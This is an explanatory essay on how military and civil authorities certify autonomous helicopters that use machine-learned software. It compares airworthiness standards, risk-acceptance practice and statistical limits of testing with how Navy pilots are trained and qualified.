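British rules allow drones to operate autonomously in every category, so autonomy alone doesn't move a drone into a stricter one, but the unit must have procedures for whatever the pilot isn't controlling. This seems sensible for a light drone over an empty range, as long as the drone stays there. If learned software chooses the route, the official needs some assurance that it cannot send the drone over the nearest town. That assurance has to come from a boundary the software can't override or from evidence about the software.

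### Where the civil regulator comes in

Military approval establishes that an aircraft is fit to fly, but not whether it may fly among airliners. An American military drone generally needs an arrangement with the FAA to leave military airspace. British rules keep large drones in segregated airspace unless they are certified and can detect and avoid other aircraft even after losing their link.

The civil regulator also matters when a company owns the aircraft, as many developers of autonomous aircraft do during early trials. Under American law, civil operations stay under FAA rules, while in public operations the aircraft flies for the government and the service takes over responsibility for its airworthiness. For civil operations, the Air Force bases its approval on the FAA certificate, even though the Pentagon's policy exempts such aircraft from a military assessment.

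Australia's draft rules let a Defence drone move between civil and military regulation. A drone under civil regulation must stay within the civil limits, but its sponsor can ask the civil regulator for an exception or temporarily put the drone under the military rules, during which time the civil rules don't apply. This flexibility is useful, but it may also let a sponsor who dislikes one regulator's answer try the other.

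Many new designs first fly under an experimental certificate. The FAA's *Airworthiness Certification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2017) allowed these certificates for research, crew training, exhibition, market surveys and showing compliance with regulations. Inspectors limited remote-control flying to a defined area and could drop some tasks for less risky drones. The pilot in command of an optionally piloted aircraft stayed on board even while someone on the ground flew it. A company can collect hundreds of flight hours this way before a military official sees the aircraft. Those hours are useful data, but the official cannot treat the certificate as a finding that the design is sound, because it is for an aircraft that has not met the ordinary standard.

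### Accepting a shortfall or requiring compliance

Military and civil officials in the United States both break the aircraft into functions and demand more careful work on software whose failure could destroy it. According to Costello and Adams, they differ when the software falls short. A military authority can record the shortfall as a risk and accept it. Nobody in civil certification has that power, and software that does not comply may keep the aircraft from getting its certificate.

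Developers may be unable to trace the behaviour of the helicopter's landing network to the detailed requirements that the software standard calls for. In that case, a military official could document the risk that the network will choose a bad landing spot, restrict it to an empty range with an operator watching, and get the right authority to accept the remaining risk. A civil official would have to wait for a standard that the network can meet, or agree with the developer on another way to show the same level of safety.

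The civil approach protects passengers and people on the ground, who have no say and can't inspect the software. A fixed requirement stays the same even when someone senior wants the aircraft, but the requirement has to make sense. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority writes in its AI strategy that if AI helps control an aircraft, "we must be absolutely certain" it will decide rightly every time. No human pilot could pass that test, and the MAA has already conceded that nobody can test such software in every condition. The Law Commission's *Recommendations to unlock safe advances in remotely piloted and autonomous drone flight* (2026), a proposal for reforming British civil law, aims for safety equivalent to crewed flight, which engineers can at least measure.

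There is a strong practical argument for the military approach. In October 2025 the civil standards bodies were still writing their process for certifying machine learning, so a strict compliance rule would have grounded such software, including software that might save lives. Accepting a risk also puts on record what the risk is and who accepted it, while a weakness in a compliant design may go unrecorded.

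The weakness of this approach is that people can only really accept a risk they understand. American military practice grades a risk by its severity and probability. If nobody can estimate how often the network picks a bad spot, the probability is a guess, and a senior official's signature doesn't make it more accurate. The MAA warns of this difficulty and wants the safety case to state the uncertainty. The person who signs may also belong to the organization that wants the aircraft, as in the Air Force's acquisition chain.

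In practice the two systems are closer than they sound. A civil experimental certificate lets an aircraft that doesn't meet the standard fly, and it relies on the same precautions as a military test clearance. British military regulation is somewhere between the two. Units must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and where the military is exempt from civil law, the results should be, as far as practicable, at least as safe as those under civil law.

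For now, risk acceptance is probably the only way to get learned software into a safety-critical role in a military aircraft, and it seems right for tests over empty land. It becomes harder to defend when the aircraft fly more often and may land where Marines are standing. If a network has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a crash on each landing, twenty test landings carry about a 2% chance of losing the helicopter, but a fleet that makes 5,000 landings will almost certainly lose at least one.

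## What evidence do certifying officials ask for, and where does it assume a pilot?

When an American military engineer signs off on part of an aircraft, the evidence usually draws on three documents. The airworthiness handbook, MIL-HDBK-516, lists what must be true of the aircraft. MIL-STD-882E, a safety standard, gives engineers a scale for grading the remaining risks. DO-178C, a civil standard that many military programmes also use, covers how carefully developers must write and check software. Engineers apply all three to uncrewed aircraft, but much of the evidence still depends on a pilot.

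### The airworthiness handbook

The Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014), better known as MIL-HDBK-516C, covers the aircraft by discipline, from structures and propulsion to crew systems, system safety and software. Each entry has a criterion (what must be true), a standard (how to tell whether it is true) and a method of compliance (what evidence will show it). For a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, a simplified entry might require accurate height readings, set a maximum error of 5 feet and call for bench tests followed by flights over surveyed terrain. The handbook is guidance, so each programme agrees with the airworthiness engineers on which entries apply and how to adapt them.

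The crew systems section explicitly covers pilots, but the assumption of a pilot is harder to spot elsewhere. If an entry calls for a clear warning of low fuel, an engineer can test whether the light comes on, and will probably take it for granted that somebody will then land the aircraft. Costello and Adams think the top-level criteria would generally apply to autonomous systems too, but they note that current criteria and standards assume deterministic behaviour.

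The US Air Force published a new edition of its airworthiness certification handbook, MIL-HDBK-516D, on May 29, 2026, according to lesliehenry1's *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026), a notice on the website of the consultancy Dayton Aerospace. The new edition drops the separate criterion but keeps the standard and the method of compliance. It also separates the checks engineers must finish before flight testing from those that can wait until operations or operational testing.

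Both editions will probably be in use for years. In *Preparing for MIL-HDBK-516D* (2025), written a year before 516D was published, Dayton Aerospace expected existing contracts to stay with 516C and new ones to adopt 516D. European authorities will face a similar choice, because the European Defence Agency's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2018) follow 516C.

Dayton Aerospace also expected the new edition to remove most criteria about process and to give each standard a specific, measurable result. That suits a landing system that must bring an aircraft down within a set distance of a mark. The change is less clearly an improvement for software, where most of the evidence concerns how developers made it. Neither notice mentions autonomy or machine learning.

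### Grading what could still go wrong

Under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), engineers list a system's hazards and grade each by severity and probability, which together give a risk level. A catastrophic hazard could kill or permanently disable someone, do irreversible environmental damage or cost at least $10 million. A negligible one could cause losses of less than $100,000, but no injury that keeps anyone off work. The figures in the first column are the standard's own examples, and programmes may use others.

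| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

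A hazard that could kill someone never gets a Low rating, however unlikely it is, unless engineers eliminate it. The rating also depends on the unit of exposure. A crash rate of two per million flight hours counts as Remote if engineers measure it per hour. Over a helicopter's life of, say, 10,000 hours, the same rate gives a 2% chance of a crash, which counts as Probable. The standard therefore requires each programme to write down its numerical definitions.

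The standard assesses software differently because the probability that a software function will fail is, in its words, "difficult at best" to determine. Engineers instead combine the severity of the hazard with the software's degree of control over the hardware to get an index from 1 to 5, which sets the minimum work required. At index 4, the programme only has to run tests aimed at safety. At index 1, it must also analyse the requirements, architecture, detailed design and code, and test in depth. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL‐STD‐882E* (2018) explains how to do these tasks. If a programme skips them at index 1, the standard classes the software's contribution to risk as High, and somebody must decide whether to fund the work or seek acceptance of the risk.

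DO-178C works similarly. Its levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety, and the higher levels require more checking. As Costello and Adams explain, civil engineers assign acceptable failure probabilities to hardware but assign software only a level of care. Completing the required tasks gives officials good reason to be confident in the software, but it doesn't establish a failure rate.

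The current edition of the safety standard appears to be the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is the 2012 text with one set of changes. In a 2024 briefing, the Department of Defense described a working group that would recommend whether to revise the standard, cancel it in favour of a non-government one, or replace parts of it.

### Flying into the ground, with and without pilots

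Suppose the cargo helicopter has two pilots and is flying low along a valley. Because of a software defect, its digital map shows a ridge half a mile from its true position. About once in 500 flight hours, an error like this would put the helicopter on course to hit the ground, and the crew misses one such error in 1,000. The figures are invented, but the steps follow MIL-STD-882E.

| What engineers record | Two pilots on board | Nobody on board |
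|---|---|---|
| Severity | Catastrophic | Catastrophic, if the helicopter costs at least $10 million or could kill someone below |
| Crash rate | 2 per million flight hours | 2,000 per million flight hours |
| Risk level | Serious | High |
| Barriers left after the map error | Two: the crew sees the ridge, or climbs when the radar altimeter sounds an alarm | None |
| Minimum work on the map software | Analysis of requirements and architecture, in-depth safety tests | The same, plus analysis of detailed design and code |
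| Evidence that the last barrier works | Crew manuals and training | None until engineers build a replacement |

If crews catch 999 of every 1,000 errors in the map software, removing them raises the crash rate a thousandfold, even though the software and the severity of a crash stay the same. In practice, engineers would struggle to calculate this increase, because accident records show only the errors that crews missed, and crews mostly did not report the ones they corrected.

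The row on barriers comes from an example scale in an appendix to the standard. If a software defect leaves no independent safeguard against a catastrophic accident, its contribution to risk is High. One remaining interlock or human action makes it Serious, two make it Medium, and three make it Low. With the pilots on board, an engineer might count two human actions and rate the defect Medium. A stricter engineer would object that the two actions aren't independent, because both rely on the same two people, who may be tired or looking the wrong way. Without the pilots, no one in the cockpit can respond to the alarm, so the rating is High.

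The map software needs more work because it now steers the helicopter, whereas pilots previously only consulted it. The alarm was already at index 1, the highest level, because pilots had to act on it immediately. It stays there if engineers connect it to the autopilot so that the helicopter climbs by itself. The standard therefore sets the same minimum for software that alerts a pilot and for software that responds in the pilot's place. Responding is much harder, because the software must also determine whether there is room to climb, while the alarm needs only the height.

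MIL-STD-882E ranks the remedies for a hazard. Engineers should first try to eliminate it, then change the design, add a protective device, add a warning, and only then rely on procedures and training. For catastrophic hazards, they should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. Crewed aircraft rely heavily on warnings, procedures and training, which do little when nobody is there to hear the warning or follow the procedure. An operator on the ground could do some of this, but at 120 knots the helicopter covers half a mile in about 13 seconds, and the link may be down. A protective device is a more dependable replacement. For example, an independent monitor can force the helicopter to climb, an approach called run time assurance.

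### Automatic landing on carriers

The Navy has already certified one system that takes over a very difficult piece of flying, landing on a ship. According to Costello, a full certification on an aircraft carrier takes several weeks in port, more than a week at sea and 30 to 40 flight hours. In December 2017 the governing test plan was 127 pages long. The Navy recertifies the system every 24 months on carriers and every 46 months on amphibious assault ships. The system may also need a full certification after a ship's overhaul, after the equipment is moved or upgraded, or when a new type of aircraft will use it.

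The main measure is where the aircraft's hook touches the deck. A Nimitz-class carrier has four arresting wires about 50 feet apart, and the ideal point is halfway between the second and the third. To pass, testers need a 95% confidence interval that puts the mean touchdown point within 15 feet of the ideal one. This is about as good as evidence gets in this field, because the test measures one physical quantity against a fixed target and everybody knows the threshold before the first flight.

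A system can meet a bound on the mean, though, and still miss the wires on some landings. For n landings with standard deviation s, the interval is roughly the average plus or minus 1.96 × s/√n. Suppose the average of 36 landings is exactly on target and the standard deviation is 40 feet. The interval is then about 13 feet either way, and the system passes. But the fourth wire is only 75 feet beyond the target, so if the landings follow a normal distribution, about 3% of them will come down past it and miss every wire. More landings would narrow the interval without making any individual landing more accurate. The real system is presumably much more consistent than this, and the testers also examine other measures.

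It also reveals little about rare faults. If the equipment sends one approach in 1,000 towards the stern of the ship, the chance of this happening at least once in 36 landings is less than 4%.

The Navy can accept 30 to 40 hours of test flights because an experienced pilot guards the controls and takes over if the approach goes wrong. The flights show that the system is accurate in ordinary conditions. Without the pilot, they would also have to show that it almost never needs someone to take over, which is a much stronger claim.

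### How much flying would be enough?

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n.

The same rule applies to flight hours. Forty hours without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the system fails less than about once in 13 hours. NAVAIR's strictest category of drone clearance has a target of at most one loss in 100,000 flight hours, and demonstrating that from flight hours alone would take about 300,000 hours without a loss. At 500 hours a year per helicopter, that would take one helicopter 600 years, or the Navy could fly 100 uncertified helicopters for six years. If one crashed, the total required would rise to about 474,000 hours.

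Even those hours count as evidence only if the flights are independent, resemble the missions the aircraft will fly, and use the same software throughout. Flying the same easy route 10,000 times provides little evidence of how the aircraft will perform on harder routes.

No crewed aircraft flies 300,000 hours before it enters service either. Engineers know from long experience how metal fatigues and how often pumps fail, and they can multiply the failure rates of independent parts to estimate how often those parts will fail together. If two independent pumps each fail once in 1,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a million hours, and testing each pump takes only about 3,000 hours. This works much less well for learned software. Two neural networks trained on the same pictures will probably misread the same unusual field, so their failures aren't independent.

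Testers can also concentrate on the hard cases. If all the danger lies in dusty landings, and the helicopter makes one every 100 flight hours, then 3,000 dusty landings without a loss provide as much evidence as 300,000 ordinary hours. That many landings would be feasible, especially with help from simulation. But testers would have to know that dust is the only danger, and a test plan can't cover the unforeseen situations in which pilots are valuable.

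### The 2015 working group

The Pentagon recognised most of this more than a decade ago. In 2011 the Secretary of Defense made autonomy one of seven research priorities, and a working group of laboratories and test organizations later studied how to test it. The resulting Department of Defense *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015) quotes a 2010 Air Force report's conclusion that a lack of suitable verification methods was preventing all but fairly low levels of autonomy from being certified. It also cites a finding by the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, that the autonomy then in use had been fielded without formal testing because of the demands of recent wars.

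The group named four challenges:

- The number of possible situations and responses grows exponentially, so nobody can test them all.
- The surroundings are unpredictable, partly because other people and machines react to what the system does.
- Interactions between parts, or between systems, can produce behaviour that nobody intended.
- The operator and the machine have to hand control back and forth, and the operator has to know when to trust it.

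It also found six gaps in the Pentagon's methods. Programmes lacked verifiable requirements, common standards for models and interfaces, suitable test ranges and skills, and ways to check a system while it was running. They could rarely reuse evidence from one stage or system in another. The sixth gap concerns the pilot. Certification and risk mitigation, the group wrote, "often assume the human operator can compensate for the brittleness" of the machine, and this would become less realistic as software grew harder to understand and links less reliable. A National Research Council report, which the group quotes, explains why the assumption had worked for so long. Officials could assess aircraft and crew separately because the standards for each were mostly independent. When the intelligence is divided between aircraft and crew, someone has to assess the two together.

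The group's five goals were better tools for writing requirements, designs that produce evidence during development, evidence that accumulates from research through operational testing, prediction and recovery while the system runs, and structured safety arguments.

Progress since then has been uneven. Run-time checking has probably come furthest, with a 2017 ASTM standard for bounding the behaviour of drones that contain complex software. The Department of Defense (2021) issued safety precepts for unmanned systems, with parts on safe machine learning and deterministic checkpoints. Costello and Adams report that participants at that year's summit on naval certification assumed for their worked example that nobody would be in or on the loop, so they could not rely on an operator to solve the problem.

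Two more guidebooks followed, both from the Department of Defense: *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) and *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025). The second offers testers many methods, including adversarial testing, assurance cases and comparison with human performance standards. It also lists 13 challenges, several of which would have been familiar in 2015. Requirements for autonomous behaviour are still often incomplete, subjective or untestable, and components that nobody can inspect still behave unpredictably in untested scenarios. According to the guidebook, removing the operator moves responsibility for safety to the designer, the developer and the tester. But it is guidance for testers, not a directive, so a certifying official can't cite it as a standard that the aircraft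 has met.

### Why a trained network defeats the usual software checks

Since testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates, software engineers also rely on knowing what each piece of code is for. Under DO-178C, developers break each requirement into smaller ones, trace those to the code, and trace the code back to the requirements. They must explain or remove any code that serves no requirement. They then check that their tests exercise the code.

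For an alarm that sounds when the helicopter is both low and descending, Level C tests must run every statement in the code. Level B tests must also make the decision come out both true and false. Level A tests must also show that each condition can change the result on its own, which here takes three tests: low and descending, low but not descending, and descending but not low. A reviewer can read the rule, trace it to its requirement and check all three results.

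A neural network might classify camera images by whether there is a truck on the landing pad. Each layer multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up and replaces negative results with zero. The code for this is a few short loops, and processing a single photograph can run every statement and make every decision come out both ways. The developers could achieve complete coverage, even by the Level A measure, with one picture of an empty pad. They would still know almost nothing about whether the network can detect a truck, because how it classifies an image depends on its weights.

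Tracing also fails, because a developer can trace "detect a truck" to the network as a whole but not to any particular weight. DO-178C requires developers to verify data files. They can do this for a table of fuel limits, where each number has a correct value, but nobody knows the correct value of an individual weight. Engineers use a network largely because they can't write a requirement for a truck in terms of pixels. The US Air Force advisory on learning software similarly warns that the usual testing and analysis may not be enough to verify such designs to the level that safety-critical functions need.

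Civil regulators and engineers are working on a substitute called learning assurance, which shifts much of the scrutiny from the code to the data. Developers state the conditions in which the network will operate and specify what the data must include, such as images of trucks in rain, at dusk and half hidden by a wall. They keep the test images separate from the training images, measure the errors, and check that the network still works when the picture is blurred or noisy. They also confirm that the version on the aircraft's computer gives the same answers as the one they tested. An official can then trace a requirement such as "detect a truck in rain" to a set of images and a measured error rate.

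This is an improvement, but the 3/n rule still applies. Demonstrating an error rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent test images without a mistake. A camera taking 30 frames a second collects that many in under three hours, but thousands of nearly identical frames of one field are closer to a single trial than to thousands. Developers also have to argue that the images represent what the aircraft will meet, so they again face the problem of situations nobody listed.

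A small trial shows what the evidence can look like. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, assessed a network that identifies military and civilian vehicles from a surveillance aircraft. They kept DO-178C for the ordinary software and added checks on the data, the trained model and the people using it. The checks found that some images had no record of the light or weather, that performance fell when the images were noisy, and that users had trouble interpreting the network's outputs in fast-changing scenes.

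Sridhar and colleagues' method turns the results into a weighted score out of 100. They propose it only for Level D software, where a failure has minor effects, and only for networks that stop learning before they fly. Such a score seems risky for anything that steers an aircraft, since good paperwork could offset poor performance in fog. Software that picks a landing spot would probably be Level A, which their proposal doesn't cover.

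The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's civil regulator, has done much of the groundwork. Costello and Adams list its two neural network studies, from 2020 and 2021, and its first machine learning guidance, also from 2021. A joint committee of two standards bodies, called G-34 at SAE in the United States and WG-114 at EUROCAE in Europe, is responsible for turning such ideas into a process that developers can follow and regulators can accept. The committee was still writing that process in October 2025.

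The civil work also began with the applications that have the most human oversight. EASA's scale of autonomy runs from Level 1A, with close human supervision, to Level 3B, with none, and the 2021 guidance covered only Level 1. A helicopter that chooses its own landing spot after losing its link would be at or near Level 3B.

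## How is a human pilot qualified, and what is the counterpart for software?

Nobody can test a helicopter pilot, or software, in every situation. The Navy trains its pilots for years and examines them several times, and then a commanding officer decides whether to trust them. Flight hours and test results inform that decision but don't settle it, so it is hard to find an equivalent for software.

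### From second pilot to aircraft commander

Most military helicopters have seats for two pilots, and a new pilot starts as the second, junior pilot. The Navy considers helicopter pilots fully qualified only when they become helicopter aircraft commanders. In 2020 Costello, who had followed several junior pilots through the process, set out the requirements from the Navy's general flying manual, CNAF M-3710.7.

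After flight school and a training squadron for their type of helicopter, the pilot joins a fleet squadron for about 36 months. To qualify as second pilot, they must show they can fly the helicopter in normal conditions and emergencies, navigate, use it for the unit's missions, and fly at night and on instruments. The emergency skills include autorotation, which means landing without engine power while air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning. The pilot also needs a current instrument rating and must pass oral or written examinations on subjects from weight and balance to first aid. Finally, the pilot undergoes a NATOPS evaluation, a standardisation check on whether they operate the aircraft as its manual requires.

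An aircraft commander needs the same knowledge and skills to a higher degree, at least 500 flight hours in total, and at least 150 hours in rotary-wing aircraft. The commanding officer can require more hours in the particular model. The pilot also completes a syllabus that starts with simple navigation flights and ends with complicated tactical ones. Other requirements are harder to quantify: the judgement to carry out all the unit's tasks, the ability to command and train a crew, and the ability to lead a detachment away from the squadron. The next commander up can waive the minimum hours for a pilot of proven ability when the unit's mission requires it.

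Five hundred hours without an accident is weak statistical evidence that a pilot is safe. By the 3/n rule, it would show only that the pilot's accident rate is below about one in 167 hours. The Navy expects much better than that, so most of its confidence must come from something other than the accident-free record.

### The oral board

Some of the evidence that a pilot is qualified comes from an oral examination in front of senior officers. Costello observed three of these boards, for candidates from two squadrons. The squadron's second in command usually led the board. Four or five other members were heads of departments such as safety, maintenance and operations, and one was a junior officer responsible for standardisation or pilot training. The typical candidate was a lieutenant, junior grade, two ranks below the department heads. The Navy chooses senior members partly to put the candidate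 under stress. A board typically lasted two hours.

The junior officer asked questions that candidates could answer from memory, such as what the oil pressure limits are at maximum continuous engine speed or how many rescue swimmers a search over water requires. The department heads asked what candidates would do in situations they might face as aircraft commanders. One squadron asked more about logistics and rescue, and the other asked more about mission-critical decisions. Candidates had to convince the senior member that they understood the situation, knew what the aircraft could do, and could think beyond the standard procedures.

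The commander of another squadron told Costello about a scenario with no right answer, in which someone asks the pilot to fly a one-way mission with no guarantee of a safe recovery. A candidate can't pass by memorising a response. Presumably the commander wants to hear how the candidate weighs the crew's lives against the mission, what else they would ask, and whether they notice that the decision may not be theirs alone.

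The board makes a recommendation, but the commanding officer decides whether to designate the pilot. By then the officer may have known the pilot for a year or more, and will have seen or heard how they behave when tired, whether they admit mistakes, and whether other crews like flying with them. None of this would count as an artifact in an engineering review, but it seems like good evidence of how the pilot will handle a difficult night of flying.

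Human qualification is also subjective. Squadron leadership changes about every 15 months and boards vary a lot, so two equally good pilots may face different tests. The process doesn't reliably produce good judgement either. Costello notes that over the previous 15 years, decisions by naval aviators had led to several fatal accidents during landings in unprepared areas. A fair comparison would measure software against actual qualified pilots, including those who made these decisions, rather than against an ideal pilot.

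Costello asked the leaders of the two squadrons about certifying an unmanned helicopter. They agreed that such aircraft were the future, and were glad nobody was asking them to sign for one. They thought engineers could program a helicopter to do simple tasks, but doubted it could act like a qualified aircraft commander when something unplanned happened.

### Jet pilots, and how a qualification ends

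The pilot of a single-seat jet has to take charge of an aircraft much earlier, because there is no second seat to learn in. But the Navy considers that pilot fully qualified only once they become a section leader, in charge of two aircraft flying together. To become one, a pilot must complete a tactical syllabus, fly a minimum number of hours in that model of aircraft and, again, earn the commanding officer's trust in their judgement in unpredictable situations. Pilots normally qualify within two and a half years of joining the squadron. One who doesn't may face a board of review on whether they should keep flying.

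The instrument rating and the NATOPS evaluation also expire, normally after about a year, and the pilot then has to requalify. A commanding officer who loses confidence in an aircraft commander can withdraw the designation, even if the pilot has passed every test.

### Operators of naval drones

The Navy asks much less of people who fly small drones. Naval Air Forces' *Guidance for the Operation of Department of Navy Group 1 and 2* (2017), an instruction for drones up to 55 pounds, sets minimum requirements for military, civilian and contractor operators. They must take two levels of a basic course, both available online, and learn the procedures for the airspace they will use. They must also train on the particular drone, its missions, the local operating area, safety reporting and risk management, and meet a medical standard. Flying in busier controlled airspace or under instrument rules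 requires additional qualifications.

The unit's commander, typically of the same rank as a squadron's commanding officer, then signs a letter designating the operator. This formally resembles the last step for an aircraft commander, but the 2017 minimums don't require a set number of flight hours or an oral board, although a command can add requirements. The lighter minimums seem reasonable for a drone weighing a few pounds, for the same reason that its flight clearance needs less evidence.

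An operator's qualification covers what the operator knows and does, and is little evidence of how well the drone makes its own choices. Costello explains that the operator of the MQ-8 unmanned helicopter programs parts of the mission before take-off and is ultimately responsible for the helicopter's safe operation. If the link fails, the helicopter flies to a planned point and lands without evaluating the spot. The operator's training still matters then, because a person had to pick a sensible point in advance. If the MQ-8 could choose a landing spot after losing its link, even an excellent operator would have contributed nothing to the choice, and better operator training would not improve it.

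### Comparing the pilot's qualification with the software's evidence

A certifying official who wanted to treat landing software like a pilot could look for the nearest software equivalent to each requirement for human pilots.

| Pilot | Nearest equivalent for software | How close is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prior education | Training data, design documents and development standards | Weak: a pilot also brings a lifetime of ordinary experience |
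| Logged experience | Test hours, in flight and in simulation | Good for one version, and copies can pool their hours |
| Oral and written examination | A bank of test scenarios | Good for known procedures, but a pass implies less about other questions |
| Check flight | Flight test against a specification | Good, and testers can repeat it far more often |
| Judgement under surprise | Tests on conditions that the developers did not expect | Poor |
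| Limited first privileges | A narrow interim clearance, with a safety pilot or operator watching | Very close |
| Currency | Regression tests, which check that a change has not broken anything, and monitoring in service | Partial: unchanged software doesn't forget, but its surroundings change |
| Medical fitness | Checks on sensors and computers before and during flight | Good for faults that the checks can detect |
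| Withdrawal | Suspending the clearance or removing the function | Easy to do, but it affects every copy |
| Personal accountability | None in the software itself | Missing: a person or organisation has to carry it |

Pilot and software qualification are probably most alike in the limited privileges each grants at first. A second pilot flies with an aircraft commander who can take the controls, and gets more responsibility as they improve. A narrow interim clearance with a safety pilot on board does much the same for software. Both arrangements let people find weaknesses while someone can still correct them.

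Software has an advantage over pilots in logged experience. If 100 helicopters carry the same version and each flies 500 hours a year, that version accumulates 50,000 hours annually. If no failures occur in that time, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about one failure per 17,000 hours, as long as future flights resemble those already flown. A squadron can't pool its pilots' hours this way, because one pilot's good record is weak evidence about another's.

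Engineers can also replay one of the software's poor landings a thousand times, with the wind changed or part of an obstacle hidden. A pilot will learn from the first attempt and fly the next one differently. Replay is limited because changing the landing also changes what the sensors would have detected next, and a simulator has to supply that data.

Using identical copies of software also saves money, because engineers can install software they have already tested in a new helicopter, while every new pilot needs training flights. Costello expects savings to be the military's largest benefit from autonomy. Testing during development would probably cost more, but the military would have no aircrew to train, and the aircraft would last longer because they would fly fewer training hours.

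Identical copies of software share their mistakes. Suppose that each of 100 pilots independently has a 1% chance of some dangerous blind spot. On average one of them will have it, and a commander may notice and ground that pilot. If the software flying 100 helicopters has the same 1% chance, there is a 99% chance that none of the helicopters has the blind spot and a 1% chance that they all do. The expected number of dangerous helicopters is one in either case, but the Navy can manage without one pilot much more easily than without the whole fleet.

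Medical fitness has a counterpart in the condition of the software's sensors. Just as a pilot shouldn't fly with blurred vision, software shouldn't pick a landing spot with a dirty laser scanner. In an article published by UMD AGRC, the University of Maryland's rotorcraft centre, Costello gives the example of a dust storm clouding the sensors, and sums up the result as "garbage in, garbage out." Flight training teaches pilots to question their own perception and check it against other sources, though they aren't always good at this. Costello remarks that pilots can be sure of their level of awareness only when they realise they have none. Software also needs some way to detect poor data in flight and respond to it, because a self-test before take-off won't find dust that arrives during the landing.

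The prior education row matters most for judgement. Before flight school, a pilot has spent twenty years learning that trucks are heavy, that children run after balls, and that a sheet of plastic can blow into a rotor, so the syllabus doesn't include these facts. A landing network may have trained on a million pictures of fields without learning any of them, and its developers may not find out until a landing depends on one of them.

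### Licensing software by examination

Several researchers have proposed licensing autonomous systems in roughly the way states license people. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, has worked on adapting human licensing tests for them. For the cargo helicopter, testing might start with questions that have definite answers, such as whether a 12-degree slope is within limits. Examiners would then test landings in a simulator and in the air, and issue a licence for certain conditions, such as daylight landings on dry ground. More tests could extend the licence to dust or darkness.

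This approach has practical advantages. The officers who qualify pilots could write the scenarios, which would add the knowledge of judgement that the eight engineering disciplines lack. An examination tests what the software does, so nobody has to explain what each weight in a network is for. A limited licence also fits the Navy's existing practice of clearing a narrow envelope first.

AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, commissioned research on the idea, and Costello describes two documents from it. One, *Pedigree-Based Training and Licensure of Autonomous Systems*, is a 2016 report by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that advises the Pentagon. It found several deficiencies in traditional testing for systems that use machine learning. In particular, someone would have to monitor such a system constantly throughout its life, not just during developmental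 and operational testing. This monitoring is closer to how a squadron treats its pilots than to how engineers normally treat a finished component.

The other document asked what might support a licence based on evidence, and grouped the possibilities into six areas:

- formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a design
- requirements and metrics
- normative oracles, which can judge whether a decision was correct
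- coactive design, which plans how people and machines will depend on each other
- the implications of systems that learn
- modelling and simulation

Costello expects the Navy's experts to need some or all of these before they accept the risk. The list shows how much a software licence would require beyond an examination. On an oral board, for example, the officers serve as the oracle, because five or six experienced officers can recognise a sensible answer that none of them had thought of. An automated examination with 100,000 scenarios needs some other way to tell a good landing spot from a bad one. Engineers who could write a complete rule for this could probably have put the same rule in the landing software.

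The main objection is that examinations work for people because examiners already know a lot about people. Suppose a board puts 40 scenarios to a pilot, who handles all of them well. If the scenarios were a random sample, this result would show with 95% confidence only that the pilot fails fewer than about 7% of such scenarios. No squadron would accept a 7% failure rate. The board also assumes that someone who reasons well about an engine failure over water will usually reason well about one over a town. Examiners have good grounds for this assumption, since they think in much the same way and have watched many pilots go on to serve in the fleet after their boards.

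Human skills tend to come in an order. A pilot who can land on a slope in blowing dust can almost certainly land on a dry, flat field, so an examiner can test the harder landing and skip the easier one. Examiners have no such grounds for skipping tests of a neural network, which may pass the hard test and fail the easy one, perhaps because the dry field has an unusual colour. It may detect a parked truck in 10,000 pictures and miss one lying on its side, which no pilot would mistake for clear ground. An examination designed for people leaves out tasks that everyone can do, and software may fail some of them.

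People make strange mistakes too, but that does not answer this objection, because their mistakes are at least familiar and the Navy has built its training, checklists and two-pilot crews around them.

The objection is weaker for a narrow task. If testers run 100,000 varied landings in a good simulator and see no failures, they can put the failure rate for similar landings below about one in 33,000. They need to make assumptions about how the software generalises only for conditions outside the tests. Officials could also learn over time which examination results predict safe flying, as they have with pilots, although a newly trained network might not follow the pattern of earlier ones. Developers would have to keep the scenarios secret or generate new ones, because a network trained on the test scenarios would pass without having learned much else.

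An examination therefore seems useful as a condition for flying a limited task and as a way to find faults early. It is poor evidence of judgement in unexpected situations, which the oral board mainly tries to assess.

### Turning a pilot's opinion into a number

Aviation has turned a subjective judgement into an engineering measure before. In the 1920s and 1930s, designers doubted that anyone could write objective standards for whether an aircraft was pleasant and safe to handle. By the 1940s, the first specifications had appeared, and they set limits on measurable quantities such as how sharply the force on the stick changes.

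Test pilots now rate handling from 1 to 10 on the Cooper-Harper scale. The pilot answers a series of fairly unambiguous questions, such as whether they can control the aircraft and whether they can do the task with a tolerable workload. Ratings of 1 to 3 mean the handling is satisfactory, and 10 means the aircraft is uncontrollable. Military specifications connect these ratings to physical characteristics, such as how quickly the nose stops bobbing after a disturbance, so a designer can aim for a specific value and expect pilots to like the handling.

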